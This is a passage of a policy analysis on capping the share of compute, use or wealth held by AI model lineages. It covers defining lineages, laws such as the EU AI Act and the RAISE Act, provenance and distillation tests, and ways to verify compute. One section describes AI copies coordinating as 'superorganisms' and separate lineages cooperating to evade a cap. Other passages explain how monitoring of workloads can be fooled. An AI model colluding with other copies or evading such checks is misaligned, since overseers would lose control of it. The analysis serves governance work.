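Lineages are nested. A1 and its descendants form a lineage inside A's, and if A's developer had built A from an older model, A's lineage would be part of that model's lineage. An ancestor's lineage always holds at least as much compute and influence as any descendant's, so a cap on every lineage is in effect a cap on the oldest ones. Whoever sets the cap must therefore decide how far back to trace ancestry.

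Tracing ancestry too far back makes the cap impossible to obey. A cap of 40 per cent needs at least three lineages, since two could hold only 80 per cent between them and the shares must add up to at least 100. In the example, tracing weights alone gives three founders, A, C and E. Counting distillation as well puts C in A's lineage and leaves only two. If A's lineage then shrank to 40 per cent, E's would hold at least 60. Complying would require someone to build a new lineage or give more compute to one that is still small. If A and E turned out to share an ancestor, that ancestor's lineage would hold 100 per cent and no lower cap could work.

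A regulator could count a model as the start of a new lineage whenever a developer trains it from randomly chosen weights. That boundary is clear if only weights count, but a model with new weights can still have much of an older model's behaviour. A rule that ends a lineage after, say, three generations would be easy to state, but a firm could evade it by running three trivial fine-tunes in an afternoon. A rule based on age would be harder to manipulate, but an old model's descendants would stop counting as part of its lineage on a fixed date, whether or not they had changed.

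### Models with several parents

D has two parents, so its descent forms a network instead of a tree. If D counts in full towards both, A's lineage holds 65 per cent and E's holds 45 per cent. These shares add up to 110 per cent because the lineages overlap, just as 60 per cent of a country's people can have an Irish grandparent and 50 per cent a Polish one. But the fourth firm's merger puts E's lineage over the cap without any action by E's developer.

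Splitting D equally brings the total back to 100, with A's lineage at 60 per cent and E's at exactly 40. But if D inherits A's habit of hiding mistakes, all of D's compute runs on a model with that habit, not just half. Equal splitting is also open to abuse, because A's developer could merge A and A1 with an obscure model, take almost nothing from it, and halve its counted share of 30 per cent. Dividing D by the proportions of the merge would prevent this, but a parent that supplies a tenth of the weights may account for more or less than a tenth of the behaviour.

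Full counting is better suited to a cap on the spread of traits. Splitting makes sense if the cap works as a budget that firms must divide among themselves.

Grouping all models with any tie of descent, however indirect, would be a mistake. D alone would connect A's family to E's, putting every model in one lineage. Laufer and colleagues found that merges were much rarer than other kinds of derivation, but they suggest that nearly all models on Hugging Face may join a single connected network as merges become more popular.

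### How laws and proposals treat derived models

Lawmakers have had to draw similar boundaries for other purposes. The European Union's AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, and a firm that modifies someone else's model can become a provider itself. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* reports that the European Commission treats the firm as a provider when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission assumes such a change if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the firm can't estimate that compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for the rest.

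CMS's *General-purpose AI models* calls the one-third compute threshold an indicative rule of thumb, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) aren't binding on providers. The Commission's *General FAQ* expects those who modify a model to become providers only in exceptional circumstances. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the threshold applies only to firms other than the original provider. Any later changes the original provider makes to its own model are part of that model's lifecycle.

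If a share cap used this rule, A1 would always count as part of A's lineage, and so would B unless the second firm used a lot of compute to train it. If A took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, B would need more than 10^25 additional operations to count as a new lineage. Small steps could also add up. Suppose three firms, one after another, each add 30 per cent to the compute in the model they receive, and the rule compares each model only with the one before it. The final model would still belong to A's lineage, even though more than half of its training compute was added after A.

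Compute is also a crude measure of how much a model has changed. A firm could use a third more compute and leave A's dispositions intact. A small amount of compute can also change a model broadly. Nief and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, made models behave badly in general. The Commission's threshold may still work well enough for determining who owes documentation and safety work.

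New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally covered distilled models, but an amendment removed them. The version the governor signed in December 2025 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million of compute to train, as well as models distilled from them at a compute cost above $5 million, according to JD Supra. The amendment followed on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendment removed both the distillation clause and the dollar threshold, in line with California's approach. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* confirms that the final definition excludes distilled models.

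The amended text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* keeps a single threshold of 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model, so it carries over when a developer modifies existing weights. C would have counted under the first version if its compute had cost enough, but it now counts only if its own training passes the threshold. The act measures a company's size by common control instead, adding up the revenues of a developer and its affiliates.

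Two proposals go further and count the training compute of a model's ancestors, including its teachers. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, by Anthony Aguirre, would include every computation whose result could have affected the model. A fine-tuned model's total would include its parent's training, and a distilled model's total would include its teacher's. The count would run backwards to the point where a human significantly changed the input. *Compute Thresholds* would instead count everything in a model's causal history back to before September 2021, including models that may have generated some of the training data. Developers could skip the count if they trained from random weights on data that provably existed before that date.

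If A took 100 units of compute to train and C took 10, both proposals would assign 110 units to C. Counting A's training again in B does no harm, because the limit applies to each model separately. In a system of shares, the same practice produces totals above 100 per cent. The web also now contains much chatbot output, so on a literal reading a model trained on recent web pages could have dozens of ancestors, each contributing only a trace. A share cap would need to set a minimum contribution for a teacher to count as a parent.

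For a cap aimed at the spread of traits, it is probably best to start by defining a lineage by descent of weights, with each model trained from scratch counted as the founder of a new lineage. The definition could be extended to include distilled models above a certain cost, as New York's discarded clause suggests. Before choosing a 40 per cent cap, the regulator would have to check that at least three founders remained.

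### When copies act as one

Ancestry matters for a different reason if related systems cooperate. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) considers software that imitates a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's work. An owner could save such an emulation at a good moment, test its loyalties exhaustively, and run any number of copies from the saved state. After a short time, a fresh copy would replace each working one, before experience could change its values. Copies that cared about a shared goal would accept deletion for its sake. Shulman calls such a group a superorganism.

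He argued that competition would favour such groups because their members could coordinate without contracts or police, and could run thousands of experiments on themselves and keep only the best results. If wages fell to the cost of running the hardware, even a modest productivity advantage would let one lineage outbid the others for hardware.

The economist Robin Hanson disagreed in *Shulman On Superorgs*. He observed that species and human organisations often achieve strong loyalty in small groups but much less in large ones, and that agents with perfectly matched values can still coordinate poorly. Copies assigned to different jobs also learn different things, and an owner who keeps resetting them to one version loses much of that learning. Hanson argued that property rights and contracts could deliver most of the same gains more cheaply, though he granted that copies of one highly trained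 worker would cooperate somewhat more easily.

A commenter on Hanson's post added that shared values can also set copies against each other. If every copy puts its own survival first, they all have the same disposition but compete for the same hardware. A group is a superorganism when its members want the same outcome. Shulman's definition fits this, since he requires only a willingness to sacrifice for the group and allows that many combinations of values could produce it.

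Like his emulations, copies of today's models start from identical weights, and an operator can restart them at any time. But they take instructions from different customers, and two copies of A that negotiate for rival companies may work against each other. If D is split between its parents, A's lineage holds 60 per cent, but that share might be divided among several groups with conflicting aims. E's lineage holds 40 per cent, and a single firm controls 35 of those 40 points and can use them all for one purpose. A 40 per cent cap would restrict A's lineage but not E's, even if E's were more powerful in practice.

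Separate lineages may also cooperate. Shulman suggested that two superorganisms could enforce a treaty through joint inspection teams, with copies from each side watching both territories and each other. Two lineages with 40 per cent of compute each could then act together with 80 per cent while both obeyed the cap. The RAISE Act addresses the human version of this problem by including a "group of persons acting in concert" in its definition of a "person".

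## How to test whether two models are related

Suppose model B may derive from model A, but B's developer claims to have trained it from scratch. Researchers have designed most provenance tests (statistical tests of whether one model derives from another) for disputes over copied models, in which A's owner would want to disprove this claim. Under a share cap, A's owner would want the claim to stand, because B's compute would then not count towards A's lineage. A regulator would therefore have to investigate for itself or rely on complaints from rivals.

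### Comparing weights

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for two models with the same architecture. The test measures the evidence against the null hypothesis that the models started training from independent random weights.

The test makes use of the fact that each layer of a model has thousands of hidden units, whose positions are a matter of chance before training. Unit 57 of one model therefore has no reason to resemble unit 57 of an unrelated model more than any other unit. Fine-tuning adjusts the units but leaves them in place, so a child's unit 57 still resembles its parent's. The test has four steps:

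1. Take the same layer from both models and measure how similar each unit in one is to each unit in the other.
2. Pair the units one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
3. Measure how closely this pairing follows the units' original order.
4. Convert the result into a p-value, the probability of so close a fit if the null hypothesis were true, and combine the p-values from all the layers.

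If a layer had only ten units, the units of two unrelated models would match in perfect order by chance about once in 3.6 million tries. The regulator treats the models as related if the p-value is below a cutoff chosen in advance.

Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 public models, which make 210 pairs. All 69 related pairs had p-values too small for the software to represent, below about 10^-307. Comparing Llama 2, an open model from Meta, with four unrelated models gave p-values from 0.16 to 0.88. The test also found no sign of a relationship between two models that they trained on the same data, starting from different random weights. Twelve of the 21 models were fine-tuned from Llama 2, so the sample is less varied than the number of pairs might imply.

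One of those twelve, Llemma, was trained on a further 750 billion tokens, 37.5 per cent of the amount used to train Llama 2. If a cap used the European Commission's one-third threshold, Llemma would probably count as the start of a new lineage, even though its weights still show that it derives from Llama 2.

The big advantage of this test is that the regulator can choose the rate of false matches. Comparing 10,000 models with one another takes about 50 million tests. With a cutoff of one in a billion, the regulator should expect 0.05 false matches, and every related pair in the study would still have met that cutoff easily.

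This guarantee holds only if the developer trained at least one of the models in an ordinary way, and a developer who wants to hide a model's descent can evade the test. Zhu and colleagues therefore offer a second version that is harder to evade and can compare different architectures. It has no mathematical guarantee, but its results were spread about as evenly as true p-values would be for 141 unrelated pairs, and were close to zero for the related pairs. It can also show which parts two models share. Zhu and colleagues used it to identify the layers of Llama 3.1-8B that Meta had probably reused in the smaller Llama 3.2-3B. This would help in testing a model that someone had assembled from the layers of two others.

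Neither version distinguishes a parent from a sibling. A1 and B would test as related because both descend from A, although neither descends from the other. This matters little if the cap applies only to founders' lineages, since A's lineage includes both. If the regulator wants to measure A1's own lineage, it also needs dates or records.

### Comparing outputs

Many firms let customers query a model but keep its weights secret. A regulator that can't demand the weights has to work from the model's outputs, and a simple measure of similarity isn't enough to tell whether two models are related. Zhu and colleagues found that some unrelated models produced outputs closer to Llama 2's than CodeLlama did, even though CodeLlama descends from Llama 2.

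*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) deals with this by comparing the suspected parent with control models known not to be the parent. To test whether B derives from A, the tester sends the same random prompts to B, A and the controls, and records the first token of each reply. Agreement between two models is the fraction of prompts on which they give the same token. For each control, the null hypothesis is that B agrees with A no more often than with that control. The tester declares a match only after rejecting all of these hypotheses, with a correction that keeps the chance of any false rejection to 5 per cent.

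Suppose B agrees with A on 45 per cent of 3,000 prompts and with the closest control on 38 per cent. A gap that large would arise by chance less than once in ten million times, so the tester would declare a match. With only 100 prompts, the same gap would arise by chance about one time in six, so the tester couldn't conclude anything.

A match shows that B is unusually similar to A, but it doesn't show that B descends from A. Two medical models that different firms trained on similar textbooks might also agree more often than the controls do. Nikolić and colleagues ran the test on two collections with over 600 models in all. With up to 1,000 prompts, about 95 per cent of matches were correct. With more prompts, the test found more of the true parents but also picked up resemblances that had nothing to do with descent, which is probably why its matches didn't become more accurate too. At 3,000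 prompts, 90 to 95 per cent of matches were correct and the test found 80 to 90 per cent of true parents.

The choice of controls matters even more. With four controls picked at random, only 55 per cent of matches were correct in the collection of larger, general-purpose models, and less than 10 per cent in the more varied collection. The models were also small by current standards, with at most 4 billion parameters.

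A newer method checks whether two models make the same mistakes. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) starts with 3,000 multiple-choice questions and selects 40 that the source model consistently gets wrong in a way that an unrelated model rarely does. It then counts how often the suspect model gives the same wrong answers. In one example, where the source was Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, its instruction-tuned descendant gave the same answer on 39 of the 40 questions. Qwen3-1.7B did so on 10, the number expected from guessing among four options. Alibaba made all three models, so a cap that defined lineages by developer would group them whatever the test showed.

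Zhang and colleagues tested 770 pairs, 98 of them related, using models with up to 14 billion parameters. With the threshold set so that 1 per cent of unrelated pairs would match, the method found 87.8 per cent of the related ones. It found 93.5 per cent in a second experiment that varied the suspect models' instructions and settings.

They also retested four older methods under the same conditions. At a 1 per cent false-positive rate, the test by Nikolić and colleagues found only 19 per cent of related pairs, mainly because the testers sent plain text to some models and chat-formatted text to others, as an outsider often must. When every model received plain text, the best older method found 82 per cent and the new one 90 per cent. Developers of a new method aren't neutral judges of its rivals, but the drop is large enough to suggest that a regulator shouldn't assume published error rates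 will hold under its own conditions.

Neither group tested its method against developers who were trying to evade it. Zhang and colleagues' method also requires detailed access to the source model. The model's owner would normally provide this access in a copyright dispute but might withhold it under a share cap.

Other researchers use similarities in output to draw family trees. In *PhyloLM*, Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024) adapted methods from population genetics and recovered known relationships among 111 open and 45 closed models. *LLM DNA* (2025) reduces each model's behaviour to a short list of numbers and builds a tree of 305 models, including some previously undocumented relationships. These trees are useful for deciding which pairs to investigate, but they are weaker evidence about any particular pair, because the usual tree-building methods place every model next to another,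 even if it has no relative in the sample.

### Detecting distillation

Distillation copies no weights, so Zhu and colleagues' test classifies a student and its teacher as independent. If the regulator wants to base C's lineage on its teacher, it needs different evidence.

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, found that the student model alone doesn't provide enough information to identify its teacher, so their method also needs an earlier version of the student, ideally from before the distillation. The tester collects answers from several candidate teachers and measures how much more probable each answer is under the student than under the earlier version. The most likely teacher is the candidate whose answers increased most in probability. Before the tester concludes that distillation took place, the leading candidate must also beat the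 runner-up by a set margin on two separate sets of prompts.

The method ranked the true teacher first for all 19 students that the researchers had distilled themselves. Detecting whether a student had been distilled at all was harder, and the method succeeded for 13 of the 19. It detected distillation in all 12 students of two reasoning models (which write out their working before answering), but in only one of the seven students of an ordinary Llama model.

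The margin is hard to set for an unfamiliar teacher. Rawat and colleagues classified 83 per cent of cases correctly when they calibrated the margin on other students of the same teachers, but about 61 per cent when they calibrated it without the teacher in question. In that second trial, they also removed the true teacher from the list of candidates, and the method wrongly identified another model as the teacher of 5 of the 19 students.

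The method detected six of seven public models known to have learned from the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. But when the testers could see only R1's final answers, not its reasoning, they never identified it as the teacher. Many companies hide or summarise their models' reasoning, so this is a serious limitation. All of these trials assume a single teacher. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) traces a student's reasoning back to candidate teachers, but its method can only partly separate their contributions when there are several.

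Rawat and colleagues could pick out the right teacher after a student had trained on just 32 of its answers. That sensitivity is useful in a copyright dispute, but a positive test doesn't show how much the student learned from the teacher. Applying a cap with a minimum contribution for teachers would require measuring that amount.

Watermarks give clearer evidence if the teacher's developer plants them beforehand. A text watermark is a slight statistical preference for certain words that a detector can recognise. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), students trained on 40,000 watermarked passages picked up the preference. The detector flagged 79 to 81 per cent of their texts, compared with about 1.4 per cent for students of an unmarked teacher. A regulator could therefore test a hundred texts to distinguish a student from an unrelated model. Later training can weaken a watermark, and this method doesn't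 work for teachers that never had one.

The laboratories' accusations in 2026 relied mainly on customer records. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Anthropic says it linked the accounts to the companies through internet addresses, request data and information from industry partners. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. OpenAI made a similar complaint in a memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives. The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat* quotes the memo as citing accounts associated with DeepSeek employees.

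Such records show who collected a model's answers and how many, but not which model was trained on them or how much they changed it. The amounts in Anthropic's account range from over 150,000 exchanges for DeepSeek to over 13 million for MiniMax. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, considers the evidence of distillation strong but says it is unclear how important distillation is to Chinese AI development. She also warns that stricter detection would probably flag some legitimate customers. Since the accusers compete with the accused, a regulator would want to inspect the logs itself.

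### False matches and penalties

When few of the tested pairs are related, many of the matches can be false even if the test is accurate. Suppose a regulator tests 1,000 pairs of models, of which 50 are related. The test detects 95 per cent of related pairs and wrongly matches 2 per cent of unrelated ones. It will find about 48 of the 50 related pairs, but it will also match 19 of the 950 unrelated pairs. If the regulator fined someone for every match, about two in seven fines would be mistakes.

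The proportion depends heavily on how the regulator chooses the pairs.

| Related pairs per 1,000 tested | True matches | False matches | Matches that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 10 | 98% |
| 50 | 48 | 19 | 71% |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 19% |

The first row might represent pairs that the regulator already had reason to suspect, and the last row might represent a blind search through a public repository. Nikolić and colleagues report high precision under conditions closer to the first case, since most of their models had a parent among the candidates. At the error rates Zhang and colleagues report, the middle row would have about 44 true matches and 10 false ones.

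Under a share cap, some of these mistakes have serious consequences. If two unrelated lineages each hold 25 per cent of compute, a false match between their founders makes them look like one lineage with 50 per cent, which puts both over a 40 per cent cap. Missing a true relationship between two large models is just as serious, because it could let a lineage exceed the cap unnoticed. Errors among models that hardly anyone uses barely matter, so the regulator could test only the models that use the most compute. The top 50 make 1,225 pairs, which is few enough to investigate properly.

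Zhang and colleagues advise against using their scores as the sole basis for enforcement. A match should instead open an investigation, in which the regulator could demand the weights and run the stricter test on the 67 matched pairs. If that test performed as well as it did for Zhu and colleagues, it would clear nearly all of the 19 false matches and confirm the others. A second test of outputs would help less, because two medical models that give similar answers to one set of questions will probably do so on the next. The weights test would also clear any pair related only by distillation, so this procedure suits a cap that treats models as related only when their weights share an origin.

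### Registering a model's parents

The regulator would have less to detect if developers had to declare descent in advance. Naming a model's parent is voluntary on Hugging Face, but a register could make it compulsory for models above a certain size. Before release, a developer would file a digital fingerprint of the weights, name the model it started from, and list any teacher models and how many of each one's answers it used. The answer counts would give a measure of how much the student took from each teacher, which distillation tests can't provide.

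A developer claiming to have founded a new lineage would have to keep the random starting weights, copies saved during training, and the training logs. An auditor could rerun a short stretch of training from one saved copy and check whether the result came close to the next. The auditor could also run the weights test on these copies, since a finished model should be related to its own early versions and unrelated to the founding models of other lineages. Rawat and colleagues' method, which needs an earlier version of the model, could use the same copies.

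Developers would reasonably object to handing over these records, which reveal how they train their models. Toner describes a compromise for sensitive disclosures in general, in which an independent auditor works inside the company's facilities under a confidentiality agreement. Under a share cap, the auditor could report only the model's parents and keep the training methods secret.

The register would also let the regulator fine B's developer for filing a false declaration or failing to keep the required records, rather than for B's resemblance to A. This would give penalties a firmer basis, because a missing record is much easier to prove than descent. A developer caught by a false match could clear itself by producing its files.

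This wouldn't work for models released before the register opened, whose developers may not have kept the necessary files. Descendants of these models could remain in use for years. If the regulator treated every gap in the records as proof of descent, it would punish careless record-keeping as well as concealment. It would have to rely on the weights where it could get them, and on much less certain evidence where it couldn't.

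## What the cap would measure: compute, deployment, wealth and authority

After a regulator decides which models belong to a lineage, it has to choose what to measure. The candidates are compute, deployment (how much people use the models), wealth and authority. To calculate a lineage's share of any of these, the regulator needs the total as well as the lineage's own figure.

| Quantity | A lineage's share | Records needed |
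|---|---|---|
| Compute | Its operations in a period ÷ all AI operations counted in that period | Chip-hours by model, from developers and cloud companies |
| Deployment | Its tokens, users or tasks ÷ those of all AI systems | Usage logs from every company that hosts models |
| Wealth | Money its instances can move without approval ÷ all money, or all money that AI systems can move | Payment and trading permissions |
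| Authority | Decisions its instances settle ÷ all decisions, with both weighted by importance | Voting rules, permissions, and tests of how often people defer |

### Compute

Compute has the best public estimates. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates how much compute five developers were using at the end of 2025, in equivalents of one Nvidia H100 chip. OpenAI used about 1.74 million, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta Superintelligence Labs 1.00 million and SpaceXAI 0.62 million. The ranges around these estimates are wide. DeepMind's true figure probably lies between 1.0 and 2.5 million, so OpenAI may not have used more than DeepMind.

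OpenAI's share of compute depends heavily on the total it is measured against. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents. But chips take time to install, and the number running is uncertain.

| What counts as all AI compute | Total, millions | OpenAI's share |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sold | 20 | 9% |
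| Chips running, if installation takes one quarter | 16 | 11% |
| Chips running, if installation takes two quarters | 12 | 15% |
| The five developers alone | 6.1 | 28% |

The last row shows what would happen if a regulator counted only registered developers and only these five had registered. A 20 per cent cap would then force OpenAI to cut back, although OpenAI would be well below the cap under the other three definitions.

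A cap based on a national total could be stricter still. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies own just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute. A lineage with half of that would dominate Chinese AI but hold less than 3 per cent of the world total. The regulator would have to decide whether to count compute that Chinese companies rent abroad, which Epoch AI leaves out.

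Hidden chips affect the total less than uncertainty about installation times does. Epoch AI cites an estimate that over 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips reached China in 2024 in breach of export controls, which is less than 1 per cent of the 16 million total. Uncertainty about installation times changes that total by 4 million.

Measured against any world total, no developer is near a 40 per cent cap today, but that could change within a few years. In a deliberately naive illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 per cent of world compute. Their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, so their combined share grows by a third each year, doubling in two and a half years and reaching about 80 per cent within five.

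### Owners, users and lineages

Figures on who owns the chips are of little use for a lineage cap. Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 per cent of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone had about a quarter of the world total, but about half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to other companies, including Anthropic. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes rented compute to the cloud company, so OpenAI and Anthropic barely appear in the figures. If the cap applied to owners, Anthropic's Claude could spread across several companies' data centres without any of them reaching the limit.

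Figures on who uses the chips are better, but they still assign compute to the company that pays for it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives Anthropic the compute used when Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude, which Anthropic pays for. It leaves out the compute that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models, which OpenAI didn't pay for. Including that compute could raise OpenAI's total by up to about 25 per cent, taking its share of chips in operation from 11 to 14 per cent. A lineage cap should count compute under both arrangements, because a model's influence doesn't depend on who pays for the compute.

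Some of a developer's compute may not belong to its main lineage. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between serving customers and research, which includes training. If lineages are defined by descent of weights, the compute used for experiments with models trained from scratch counts towards new lineages.

Counting only inference (running finished models) would avoid this problem but leave out training, which determines what the next generation will be like. The two are also hard to separate, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that they may become indistinguishable as models do more computation in use. The regulator would probably do better to count both and require developers to say which lineage each research project belongs to.

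### What to include in the count

Published rules for counting compute mostly deal with how much went into developing one model. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) offers seven:

1. Count all of a project's costs and compute.
2. Exclude what others spent on existing open resources.
3. Exclude activities undertaken only to reduce risks to society.
4. Allow reasonable estimates.
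5. Require itemised reports.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and compute.
7. Update the thresholds and standards regularly.

Most of these principles would suit a share cap. The second avoids counting an open ancestor's training twice. The third would create a loophole. A developer might use thousands of copies of a model to monitor other AIs for dangerous behaviour. Those copies would still spread the lineage's traits and give it influence, so a share cap should count them.

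Sources disagree about whether to count failed experiments. *Practical Principles* criticises an industry recommendation to leave out discarded branches of training. *Keep the Future Human*, like that recommendation, would leave out trial models that people chose to discard. This makes sense for measuring how much computation shaped the final model. But a share of all compute used over a quarter has to include discarded runs, because they occupied chips that nobody else could use.

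A share cap also needs figures for every variant in use, because a mediocre variant with many users matters more to a lineage's share than an excellent one that nobody runs. Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute*, an industry brief, recommends that developers report only on the best variant of each foundation model every six months, because covering all of them would be extremely expensive.

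Whether a lineage complies with a compute cap can depend on the length of the accounting period. For example, a lineage might use 10 units of compute in each of three quarters and 50 in the fourth, when it trains a new model, while all other lineages together use 60 units every quarter. Its share would be 45 per cent in the fourth quarter but only 25 per cent over the year, so it would exceed a 40 per cent cap measured quarterly but not one measured annually. Annual figures are fairer to developers that train in bursts, but they would let a lineage hold most of the world's compute for several weeks.

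### Checking what the chips are doing

A lineage near its cap could understate its compute by recording its work as another lineage's, or by leaving work out of the records.

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rates the readiness of twenty mechanisms for governing AI in use. The basic metering already exists, since Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon count the tokens in each request to bill customers. A regulator would still need to know how much computation each model uses per token. Ansari also concludes that the mechanisms work only if the company running the models cooperates, and rates none of them adequate against a well-resourced state that wants to cheat.

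Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* proposes requiring developers to report the total operations used to train and run any model above 10^25 operations or 10^18 operations per second. Developers would start with quarterly estimates and eventually attach cryptographic proof to each output. Only about 500 H100s at their rated maximum can reach 10^18 operations per second, so these reports would cover any model with a noticeable share of compute, unless thousands of small owners each ran their own copy.

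An inspector could find mislabelled work by rerunning a sample. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) describe a way to check the results in *DiFR*, which relies on models using random numbers to choose tokens. An inspector who has the model, the prompt and the seed that generated those numbers can predict nearly every token. In their tests, over 98 per cent of tokens matched, and rounding explained the rest. They could tell within 300 tokens when a provider had substituted a compressed version of the model. If a data centre recorded lineage A's work as lineage E's, a rerun with E's model should reveal the mismatch quickly.

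Owners of closed models may not want to give an inspector the weights. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, describes a way for the provider to prove that it followed the declared computation while keeping the weights secret. An ordinary processor can check such a proof in about 10 milliseconds, but producing one for a very small model (0.6 billion parameters) took 450 seconds on a GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI. With the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation and still pass. These are one independent researcher's own results. Even a perfect proof would not show what the provider's other chips were running.

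Computing work that isn't recorded needs to be checked by physical measurement. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) reports measuring the electricity that a single GPU drew while it ran seventeen language models and various other programs. From these measurements, a classifier could tell training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models it hadn't seen.

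Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, uses a different method that needs no examples of cheating. The inspector records the current while the GPU does its permitted work, then looks for current that differs from those recordings. The method detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

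At that false alarm rate, 100,000 GPUs would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, although the rate is very uncertain because it is based on a single alarm. An operator could also corrupt the recordings. When Kimpson slipped 18 short stretches of training into the 340 used to set the alarm threshold, the method stopped detecting one of the disguised training runs entirely. All of these trials tested whether training could be told apart from permitted work, whereas a share cap requires telling one lineage's inference from another's.

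The inspector could combine physical checks with records for the whole data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a design that would fingerprint and timestamp all traffic entering and leaving a data centre. The operator would later have to show that its declared work accounts for that traffic. For example, an operator might say that A used 30 per cent of a data centre's capacity, E used 50 per cent, and the other 20 per cent sat idle. A's share of the work would then be 37.5 per cent. If A secretly used the idle chips, its share would be 50 per cent, which would exceed a 40 per cent cap, so the inspector should look hardest at the capacity declared idle.

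None of this helps with data centres the inspector doesn't know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) relies on a single study for its claim that outsiders can detect facilities with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s. If that threshold is right, hiding 1 per cent of the world's running compute would take at least sixteen facilities just below it. Secret sites are a serious worry for a ban on training dangerous models, because one site could be enough to break it, but they are less of a worry for a cap on shares.

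### Deployment

The amount of compute a lineage uses may be a poor guide to how many people depend on it. Deployment is a closer measure, but the result depends on whether the regulator counts users, tasks or tokens. In an invented example, lineage A answers short questions from the public and lineage E writes software for a few companies.

| Measure | A | E | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 10 million | 100,000 | 99% |
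| Tasks | 90 million | 1 million | 99% |
| Tokens | 45 billion | 100 billion | 31% |

Small differences in the counting rules can change token totals a lot. A software agent rereads the same files many times, and providers record these cached tokens separately. If 80 billion of E's tokens are rereads and the regulator excludes them, A's share rises from 31 to 69 per cent. Different models also divide the same text into different numbers of tokens.

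Public usage figures cover only parts of the market. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has around one billion users, but many of them also use other companies' models, so adding up every lineage's users to calculate shares would count some people more than once. Counting only a developer's own customers would miss those who reach its models through other companies' clouds, which Epoch AI estimates brought in about 20 to 25 per cent of Anthropic's revenue from running models in 2025. Data from a marketplace popular with programmers would overrepresent coding relative to ordinary conversation.

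Open models are the largest gap in usage data, since people can run them on their own machines without reporting anything. This makes the shares of closed models look larger than they are. A regulator could ask a random sample of people and firms which models they use, though many would not know which model a product runs on.

Revenue is easier to audit than usage and can give early warning of a change. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Reports suggested that its spending on compute would only double between the first quarter and the second. But revenue doesn't count free users, and it would rise if a company raised its prices.

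Tasks are probably the best unit for a cap meant to limit the spread of traits, if the regulator can group them by importance. Otherwise, providing a recipe would count as much as designing a bridge.

### Wealth

AI systems generally can't legally own property, so a cap on the wealth they own would count every lineage's share as zero, even if one managed half the world's investments. Counting the owner's assets instead would go too far, since all of a bank's assets would count toward a chatbot's lineage even if the bank used that chatbot only for customer service.

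A lineage's wealth is better measured by what an agent can do with money before a person has to agree. Suppose a company holds $2 billion and lets an AI agent trade from a $100 million account. The agent can make up to 50 trades a day, and any trade above $10,000 needs approval, so it can move at most $500,000 a day on its own. Depending on the definition, a cap could count the company's $2 billion, the $100 million in the account, or the $500,000 a day the agent can move without approval.

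The last figure is the most useful, but it depends on whether the person who reviews large trades actually checks them. If the reviewer approves every trade within seconds, the agent effectively controls the full $100 million. The figure can also be too low if the agent can borrow. If agents from A and E can both trade from the account, counting it in full for each would count the same money twice.

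Nobody can work out a lineage's current share of automated payments from its share of compute. A lineage with 10 per cent of compute might handle most of the world's automated payments or none of them. Estimating its share of payments would require data on payment permissions, which companies don't normally publish.

A cap on wealth would also have to specify whether a lineage's share is measured against the money AI agents control or against all money. If AI agents together controlled only a millionth of the world's money, one lineage could have 90 per cent of that and pose little danger, yet a cap on its share of AI-controlled money would already restrict it. A cap on its share of all money would not restrict it until the amounts were large enough to matter, and by then the money would be harder to take away.

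### Authority

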